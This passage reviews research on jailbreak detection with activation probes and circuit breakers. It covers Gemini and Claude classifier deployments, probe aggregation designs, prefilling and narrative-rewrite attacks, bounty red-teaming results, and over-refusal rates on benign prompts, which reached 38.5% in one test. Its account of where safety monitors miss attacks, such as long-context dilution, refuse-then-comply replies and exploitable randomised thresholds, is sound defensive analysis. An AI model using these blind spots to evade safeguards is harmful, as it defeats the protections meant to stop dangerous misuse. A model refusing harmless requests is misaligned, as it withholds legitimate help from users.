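The last-layer version on Llama-2-7B has an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. With those scores, it would catch nearly every harmful prompt but also flag about 80% of benign ones, far above the intended 5%. The selected layer on the same model would have a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 15%. These estimates depend on the mix of test prompts, but the last-layer result suggests that the 5% threshold did not work as planned.

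In a further comparison, FrameShield reaches 96% accuracy on published jailbreaks for Llama-3-8B, while Llama Guard reaches only 60%. Llama Guard's F1 of 0.75 matches a test with only harmful prompts at that accuracy. FrameShield's F1 of 0.86 is too low for such a test at 96% accuracy, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same prompts.

Some of GoalFrameBench's benign prompts use almost the same film-script framing as the harmful ones. FrameShield could tell these apart only if the framing vectors still contain information about the goal, and the paper does not report separate results for these prompts.

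Detectors that learn only what benign inputs look like tend to mistake unfamiliar benign inputs for attacks. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) reported this problem in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, which studied models that take images as well as text. Testing can miss the problem when the benign test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. In such a test, a simple anomaly detector that Hua and colleagues fitted to 414 benign examples had an AUROC of 0.994. Their own method compares an input's distance from known benign examples with its distance from known malicious ones. An unusual but harmless prompt is far from both, so it doesn't automatically get a high attack score.

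### Layers that respond to jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* also looks for a general signature of jailbreaking. It stacks the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array, with one dimension for prompts, one for tokens and one for the numbers in each vector. It then approximates the array X by a sum of simple patterns:

X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ

For each pattern r, the vector a records how strongly the pattern appears in each prompt, b records where it appears in the text, and c records which parts of the activation vector it involves. The symbol ∘ denotes the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. A small classifier for each layer uses the prompt weights a to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts. The model then skips the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal.

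The researchers tested skipping the layers on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, so that learned refusals wouldn't inflate the result. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94 of 100 benign prompts. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 85% for the jailbreaks and from 88% to 97% for the benign prompts.

These intervals cover only sampling error. The training and test prompts come from the same collection, and detectors of all kinds tend to do well on such tests. The study also excludes attacks generated by automated optimisation. The result is therefore evidence about familiar, hand-written styles of jailbreak.

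The wider analysis also includes models such as GPT-J, which was never trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The researchers found similar separation between jailbreak and benign prompts across their models. The signature therefore doesn't depend on safety training, and it could reflect the unusual style of jailbreak prompts as easily as their harmful content. The paper also notes that a layer where the two kinds of prompt separate well isn't necessarily one that causes the jailbreak.

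### Transfer to attack methods left out of training

All these detectors face new attack methods after training. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this with an unusually wide range of attacks, applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total may include the unmodified requests.

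The researchers trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, as judged by an automated grader. Every request in the dataset is harmful, so the probes don't separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They tried a linear probe, a small neural network and a small transformer, using the activation of the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. They balanced the data so that half the attempts had succeeded.

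When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. A probe could achieve some of this accuracy by recognising the attack method without using the request, because the method is a good guide to whether an attack succeeds. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%.

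Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out a different one each time. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below chance, and the mean was typically under 70%. Only a small share of probes exceeded 80%, and all three types of probe transferred poorly. The exception was Ministral-8B, where probes transferred consistently better. The researchers describe this model as lacking safety fine-tuning, and it was by far the easiest to jailbreak, with a best success rate above 90%.

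Accuracy below chance means that some features associated with success for the training attacks were associated with failure for the new one. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. Shifting the activations as the non-linear probes indicated made the models comply more or less often, so the features affect the models' behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

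This is strong evidence against a universal sign that a jailbreak will work, but weaker evidence against a universal sign of harm. A model could represent a request as harmful in the same way under every attack and still comply for different reasons. Fomin's results support that distinction, because leaving all the other jailbreak datasets out of training barely affected how well his probes detected jailbreaks.

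### Reading the prompt or the start of the reply

A probe on the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it can't use information from after generation starts. This matters for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested several defences that act on activations at prompt time. One of them, AlphaSteer, which steers activations towards refusal, reduced attack success to 0% on three other kinds of attack, but prefilling still succeeded 50% of the time.

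Mitra therefore moved the probe to the reply. After the model generates the first few tokens, the system averages their activations within each layer. A logistic regression classifies the average from one layer, which Mitra chose by cross-validation. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system stops the reply and replaces it with a refusal.

The AUROC was between 0.968 and 1.000 on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Mitra reports that stopping flagged replies cut prefilling success to 0 out of 40 on every model, with no false positives on the benign prompts. With only 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. Training probes on more varied benign examples cut their false positive rate from 80–100% to nearly zero.

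Prefilling doesn't conceal the request. The attacker can state it plainly and rely on the opening words to get an answer, so the near-perfect scores are not evidence that the probe would recognise an encrypted or fictional request once the model began to answer it. The best layer for the probe ranged from 1 to 17 depending on the model. A probe on the first layer has little processing to draw on, so in some models it may mostly be recognising typical opening words.

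Mitra limits the claim to the standard family of prefilling templates, because transfer to other templates depended on which layer the probe used. In a combined system, the response probe caught prefilling attacks, while AlphaSteer handled attacks that disguise the meaning of a request. Together they stopped 98.3% of attacks on Mistral and 99.4% on Llama.

Reading the reply should still help with concealed requests in principle, since the model has to start working on the real task. But the start of the reply may not be enough, because He et al. found that some jailbroken models refuse first and then answer anyway. In one example, the activations resembled an ordinary refusal during the opening tokens and later moved to the safe side of the probe. A system that checked only the first few tokens could treat such a reply as a refusal and let the rest through. Checking throughout the reply would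 avoid this, but each extra check could raise a false alarm.

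## How do activation probes perform under conditions close to real use?

In January 2026, two companies published tests of probes on their own production models. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, built probes that use Claude's activations while it answers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On many kinds of attack, the probes did about as well as text classifiers that cost far more to run. But the results depend heavily on how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens, and a design that handles one kind of attack well can miss nearly all attacks of another kind.

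### Why averaging hides a short harmful passage

The simplest Gemini probe takes the activation x of each of a prompt's n tokens, at a layer halfway through the model. It multiplies each activation by the weights w and averages the results:

f_mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Averaging the token scores works when most of the prompt is about the harmful request. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful passage. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the long prompt would also flag many ordinary ones.

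Training on long prompts helps, but it made training cost 22 times as much in Kramár and colleagues' experiments, so they looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### Attention, maximum and rolling-window aggregation

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant. It passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector y. It then has several "heads", each with a learned vector q that sets a token's weight and a learned vector v that sets its score:

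f_attention = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Attention delays dilution but does not prevent it, because each token's weight is a share of a total that grows with the length of the prompt. If exp(q·y) is 148 for each of the 100 harmful tokens and 1 for every other token, the harmful tokens have 99% of the weight in a 200-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

The MultiMax design takes the highest-scoring token for each head instead:

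f_MultiMax = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless text can't lower this score, but it can raise it, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a token with an unusually high score. If one harmless token in a million has such a score, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. For one head, with windows of ten tokens, the score is

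f_rolling = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ], where j runs from t − 9 to t

Here αⱼ is token j's attention weight and vⱼ is its score. Text outside the window can't dilute the score of a harmful passage. A single odd token also has less influence than under a pure maximum, unless its attention weight is high too. Kramár and colleagues chose this design, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, for their further experiments.

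They also tested an older design that keeps the weights of a mean linear probe but replaces the overall average with a running one. Each new value is the average of the current token's score and the previous value, and the prompt's score is the highest value reached.

### How the Gemini study weights its errors

Kramár and colleagues compare the methods by combining error rates on nine test conditions into one number. False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. The weights reflect a judgement that ordinary users should almost never trigger the monitor, while occasional flags on innocent security questions are acceptable.

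The formula in the paper applies a weight to each condition separately, but the reported totals fit a formula that applies the weights to group averages:

E = (50F_ordinary + 2F_hard + 5M) / 57

F_ordinary and F_hard are the average false positive rates on ordinary prompts and hard negatives, and M is the average share of attacks missed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also prompted to act as a text classifier, F_ordinary, F_hard and M are about 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%. These averages give the reported error of 2.0%, whereas separate weights for each condition would give 3.1%.

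A detector that never flags anything would have a weighted error of 5/57, or 8.8%. A detector with a weighted error of a few per cent can therefore still miss a large share of attacks.

### Results on the Gemini test conditions

The table shows the share of attacks missed in four of the five harmful conditions, and the false positive rate on ordinary long prompts.

| Method | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Known jailbreaks | Narrative rewrites | False positives, long prompts | Weighted error |
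|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, maximum in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe (rolling windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
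| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The mean linear probe looks adequate on short attacks but misses 70.5% of the known jailbreaks, which are disguised versions of those attacks. The running-average probe has the same training and also flags about 1% of ordinary short prompts, but it misses only 3.0% of the jailbreaks. The learned weights evidently still responded to something in the disguised prompts, and the overall average hid it. But the running-average probe also flags 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so some of its recall may come from flagging anything that briefly looks suspicious.

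The attention probe detects nearly all the known jailbreaks but misses 87.9% of long-context attacks. It also flags none of the ordinary long prompts, as expected if long contexts dilute the signal. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' description of the probe as flagging too much in long contexts. Taking the maximum instead catches every long-context attack but flags 44.0% of ordinary long prompts.

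The selected probe avoids both problems. Its main weakness is the narrative rewrites, where it missed 183 of 431 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89, a difference far too large to be sampling error. Flash also missed fewer multi-turn attacks (13.5%, against 26.3% for the probe). A language model can assess the purpose of a whole story or conversation, which may be difficult for a probe that checks for ten suspicious tokens in a row.

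But aggregation also affects results on the rewrites. The rolling-window probe missed 23.0% of them, almost as few as Flash, when it had the same kind of training and used the maximum over tokens at test time. However, it flagged 12.8% of short hard negatives, compared with 6.7% for the selected probe. The researchers preferred the selected probe because its results varied less between training runs.

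### How firm the comparison is

In the paper's main results, the rolling-window probe with maximum aggregation has a weighted error of 2.5%. This is lower than the 3.7% for Flash Lite, the cheapest language model, but higher than the 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results do not support the paper's claim that the probe outperforms all the language models.

Whether the probe or the language model is better also depends partly on how many missed attacks a defender would accept to avoid one false alarm. An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%). But its threshold was then so high that it missed 69.6% of the narrative rewrites, and a detector that flagged nothing would have had an error of 1.9%.

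Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They resampled these runs to check whether the ranking was due to chance. The selected probe beat the mean linear probe in every resample, but it beat another leading design in only 51%, which is no better than chance. The uncertainty intervals for probes reflect only this variation between training runs. Those for language models reflect only the uncertainty from the test set's limited size, so the two aren't comparable.

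The linear baseline may also be weaker than it should be. On public datasets, the same training setup gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression in an earlier study reached at least 0.94. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better training might reduce the 70.5% miss rate on jailbreaks, but it would probably not solve the long-context problem, which comes from the averaging.

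The design that matched the selected probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. After trying about 2,500 designs, it arrived at one that also takes maximum values across tokens and had a weighted error of 2.5%. The search used some long-context prompts to choose between designs, so this design's good long-context results are less surprising than those of the selected probe, which was chosen without such prompts.

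### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A defender doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a cascade, a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. The Gemini cascade has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score is between them, the language model decides.

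Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade can be more accurate than Flash because the probe is sometimes right about a prompt that Flash gets wrong, but the evidence for an improvement is weak, as the uncertainty intervals overlap. The saving in cost is much clearer, since the cascade sends only a small share of prompts to Flash. The paper gives two figures for that share at the best setting, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

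A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If a well-written story scores below τ₁, it isn't passed to the language model, even if that model would have detected the attack. Lowering τ₁ sends more such prompts to the language model but uses more compute.

Some cascades choose at random between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by resending the same prompt until the cascade applies the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error never needs randomness, so a defender who cares mainly about accuracy can avoid this risk.

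### Training a probe to score a reply as it appears

The Gemini probes score a complete prompt. Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, scores the exchange again at each token of the reply, so it can stop Claude partway through an answer. The probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector ψ and computes a raw score, or logit:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, including the harmless parts of harmful ones. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless chemistry, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, because one of the two exchanges is harmful. The probe should give the opening a low score and raise it only when the harmful content appears.

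Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. Logit smoothing averages the raw scores over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ zₜ₋ₖ, where k runs from 0 to M − 1

With M = 16, a single token whose score is 16 points too high raises the average by only one point, so smoothing stops isolated spikes from ending a reply. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens.

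The other change is a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and this version gives most weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label y. The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. If a harmful exchange scores −4 in its opening and +4 later, the later position has almost 3,000 times the weight, so the probe can score the opening low with hardly any penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to end the reply.

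Both changes helped. Attack success was highest with neither and lowest with both, and a window of about 16 tokens worked best.

### Results on recorded attacks

For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They then tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get dangerous information. The training data contained no exchanges from these red-teamers, which keeps variants of one person's idea from appearing in both the training and test data.

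Attacks succeeded in about 1.4% of the 7,000 exchanges, or roughly 100, against a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe's recall may be below 98.6%, because an attack can fail even if the probe doesn't flag it.

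A weighted average of the probe's logit and the Haiku classifier's logit did better than either one alone or a combination of the two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe adds more new information than a second text classifier does. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which makes the combined result look somewhat better than it would on new data. The effect is probably small, since equal weights were close to the best.

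The recorded attacks cover a narrower range of lengths than the Gemini conditions because Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. The 1.4% figure is therefore not evidence about requests buried in very long prompts.

The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers, though the paper doesn't report how many more. This difference didn't show up on WildChat because all the classifiers were calibrated to the same refusal rate there. A system that refuses one in a thousand general conversations could refuse a chemist much more often, and measuring this would require a separate set of benign science questions.

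### The production system

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the final score is

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Unlike the Gemini cascade, where the language model alone decides uncertain cases, Anthropic's system still uses the probe's score after the second classifier has assessed the exchange. An escalated attack therefore gets through only if both the probe and the classifier are wrong, or one of them is badly wrong.

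In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false positive rate may be lower. Since nearly all traffic is benign, it can't be much higher.

The probe-based system flags 0.050% of traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. In their own tests, however, an intermediate system built from a cascade of text classifiers flagged only 0.036%. The probe-based system therefore flags nearly 40% more traffic than the cascade it followed, though it uses about an eighth as much compute.

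### Human red-teaming and the vulnerability discovery rate

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each complete system. Participants received eight dangerous questions and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them, with a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer of a model without safeguards. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts.

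| System | Relative running cost | Traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

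Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-based system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

The probe-based system has the lowest discovery rate, but one discovered vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most robust. If its true rate matched that of the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7, with one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations understate the uncertainty because they assume independent attempts. People build on their earlier attempts, and an average of 114 attempts an hour suggests that many were automated or slight variations.

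The conditions also changed between the tests. The systems protected different Claude models, and before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems. To exclude people who weren't red-teaming, the attempt count leaves out users whose queries triggered the classifier 5% of the time or less, so the classifier under test partly determines the number of attempts used as the denominator for its own results.

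In these data, the probe-based system used much less compute than the earlier classifiers, with no obvious loss of robustness. That is useful in itself, since compute requirements had limited the use of those classifiers.

Bounty participants are not necessarily the strongest attackers. They found no strategy that worked on every question against the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result for the probe-based system, so the absence of a universal jailbreak in the bounty may reflect the limits of the participants as much as the strength of the defence.

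### Static sets and paid red-teaming compared

The 1.4% success rate on recorded attacks and the one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measure different things. A recorded attack succeeds if it gets one harmful answer, while a strategy in the bounty has to work on at least six questions to count as a high-risk vulnerability. A system could therefore let through 1% of individual attacks and still have no high-risk vulnerability if each successful attack worked on only one or two questions.

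Recorded attacks are better for comparing designs. Researchers can test every classifier on the same exchanges at the same WildChat refusal rate, so they can measure in an afternoon how a change such as smoothing affects the results. But the people who wrote those attacks were adapting to earlier systems and couldn't look for what the new probe misses. In that sense, the 7,000 exchanges are a static attack set.

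When a system blocks one approach, paid red-teamers try another, and the hours they need give a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. But paid red-teaming is expensive and produces few successful attacks, which makes it hard to compare similar systems.

Red-teaming a complete system can reveal failures unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes acted as jailbreaks. A classifier also cannot screen traffic it never receives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the company first deployed them. Neither a static test set nor a bounty on the public system would have revealed that gap.

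The two January studies share other limits. Each covers one area of harm, and cyberattack requests are unusually hard to separate from legitimate work, so results from one area may not carry over to the other. The main datasets are private, so outside researchers cannot check the labels or run their own probes on the same prompts. Neither the Gemini study nor Anthropic's reports a false positive rate for benign requests with the same disguises as the attacks.

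### Typos and model updates

Real traffic also contains harmless changes that can disrupt a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines typing errors, which usually leave the model's understanding of a request intact. A typo strongly rotates the activation at the affected token, but the effect fades quickly over the tokens that follow. A typo can therefore disrupt a probe that reads a single nearby position. A probe that takes the maximum score over all tokens might raise a false alarm if just one distorted activation scores high. The paper's remedy is to add text after the user's message, on a separate branch of the computation that the user never sees, and read the activations after that text. By then the effect of the typo has weakened, and the probe can still separate the two classes.

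A probe's weights and threshold fit one version of a model, but developers often fine-tune a model or compress it to make it cheaper to run. These updates affect every activation at once. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes that stay the same while the model changes. An update can make the old threshold wrong without much changing how the probe ranks prompts, and ranking metrics such as AUROC missed most of the damaging updates. Measuring the false positive rate at the deployed threshold on a trusted set of benign prompts caught most of them. A general test for changes in the data also caught most, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too.

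The benign check needs no new attack data, so a developer can run it after every update. It is less useful for finding an update that lowers the scores of attacks but leaves benign scores unchanged. Finding such an update requires a set of known harmful prompts.

### Probes in deployed safeguards

By the autumn of 2026, all three companies had reported using probes in products or appeared to be doing so. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They give test results for research probes but no separate figures for the deployed ones.

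OpenAI added "activation classifiers" with GPT-5.6. In a preview of the system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI says these classifiers monitor two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, and can stop unsafe answers during generation. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says the reply pauses while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. This is again a cascade, in which the activation classifiers trigger a more careful check.

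OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure covers the whole set of safeguards, so the activation classifiers' share is unknown. A system can also block more by catching more attacks or by stopping more innocent work, so the figure doesn't measure recall or the false positive rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards add friction for benign users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

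The clearest description of a 2026 deployment at Anthropic comes from the vendor NeuralTrust, which says that the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen all traffic and a language model classifier to examine flagged conversations, as in Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic's own system card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, describes cybersecurity classifiers that make the system fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and it reports internal and external red-teaming of these safeguards. That description would fit either a probe or a text classifier.

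The most detailed jailbreak tests in these documents don't include the activation probes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the model without its production classifiers. One used a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an automated attacker that had played no part in training, and the other used adaptive attackers that could change strategy over several turns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. OpenAI also uses automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks that its full set of safeguards should cover, and it retests old jailbreaks before each release. But the refusal rates it publishes measure how well the model resists attacks by itself, so they can't be used to estimate how many more attacks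 the activation classifiers would stop.

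## How are defences that alter a model's representations tested?

Testers judge an altered model by how often attacks succeed and how well it still handles ordinary requests. Circuit breakers did very well on both measures in their first evaluation, cutting average attack success by about 90%. Later tests found that they stop many disguised requests but not all, often fail in multi-turn conversations, and make a model refuse far more harmless prompts that look suspicious. The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because altered models are unusually hard to grade.

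### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin its reply with a refusal. If an attack gets past that point, the model can still write the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues instead try to disrupt the activations the model uses while writing such an answer. They call their main method representation rerouting.

Training uses two sets of examples. The harmful set contains short harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set contains material that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and the prompts in XSTest. For Llama 3, it also includes correct refusals.

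A safety-trained model may respond to a harmful request by preparing a refusal, and training would then change the wrong activations. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some harmful examples and kept only the answers.

Training compares two copies of the model on the same text. The original copy M stays frozen, and only the second copy, M_cb, changes. For a harmful example x_s, the rerouting loss is

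L_s = ReLU( cos( h_M(x_s), h_cb(x_s) ) )

Here h_M and h_cb are the activations of the two copies, and cos is their cosine similarity. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an original activation is (3, 4), in two dimensions for simplicity. If the new one is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If the new one is (−4, 3), it is at right angles to the original, so both the cosine and the loss are zero. Turning it further away would make the cosine negative, but the loss would stay at zero.

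For an example x_r from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_r = ‖ h_M(x_r) − h_cb(x_r) ‖₂

The total loss combines the two, with weights that change during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

Here, t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both terms. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

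The rerouting loss specifies which activations the model should avoid, but not what it should write instead. An altered model may therefore refuse or produce nonsense.

Zou and colleagues argued that the method should work on unfamiliar attacks because the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that elicits it. If that is true, a defender only has to collect a good range of harmful answers, not examples of every possible attack.

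### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with harmful requests from HarmBench. They graded the answers with HarmBench's classifier and checked the grades by hand. For comparison, they included R2D2, a related Mistral model that the HarmBench researchers had trained against one automated attack, GCG. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

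| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Automated search (GCG) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by a language model (TAP-Transfer) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
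| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling the reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Direct changes to input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Direct changes to activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers reduced average attack success by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, without training against any of these attacks. R2D2 resisted the attack it was trained against but remained vulnerable to the two rewriting attacks. Those two were also the most successful text attacks on the Mistral model with circuit breakers. The evaluation included rewording and translation but did not separately test encoded, split or multi-turn requests.

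Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3.

The method also worked in two other settings. With a model that takes images as well as text, optimised images got harmful answers to 91.0% of requests before the change and 14.3% after it. When Zou and colleagues forced an AI agent to start its reply with a tool call, it complied with 82% of harmful requests before the change and 14% after it.

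Zou and colleagues chose their defence's training settings using static attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Those prompts are separate from the test prompts but come from the same benchmark, so the settings may suit HarmBench better than other data. The researchers removed training examples whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench's. But when they trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model's protection depended largely on how close the test category was to its training category.

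Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same two sets. The probes checked every token of the reply and replaced the whole reply with a refusal if they flagged any token. The researchers set the probes' thresholds so that both defences refused about the same share of ordinary requests. The success rates below are averaged over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

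| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers did better than the probes on average, even though the attacker didn't know about the probes or try to evade them. The neural network probe came fairly close, though, and on Mistral it did slightly better than circuit breakers against two of the attacks. This is one of the few comparisons between reading activations and altering them that uses the same training data for both and controls for over-refusal.

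### Refusals of harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

An outside test gave a much less favourable result on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding circuit breakers to Llama 3 raised its refusal rate on a sample of these prompts from 4% to 38.5%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%.

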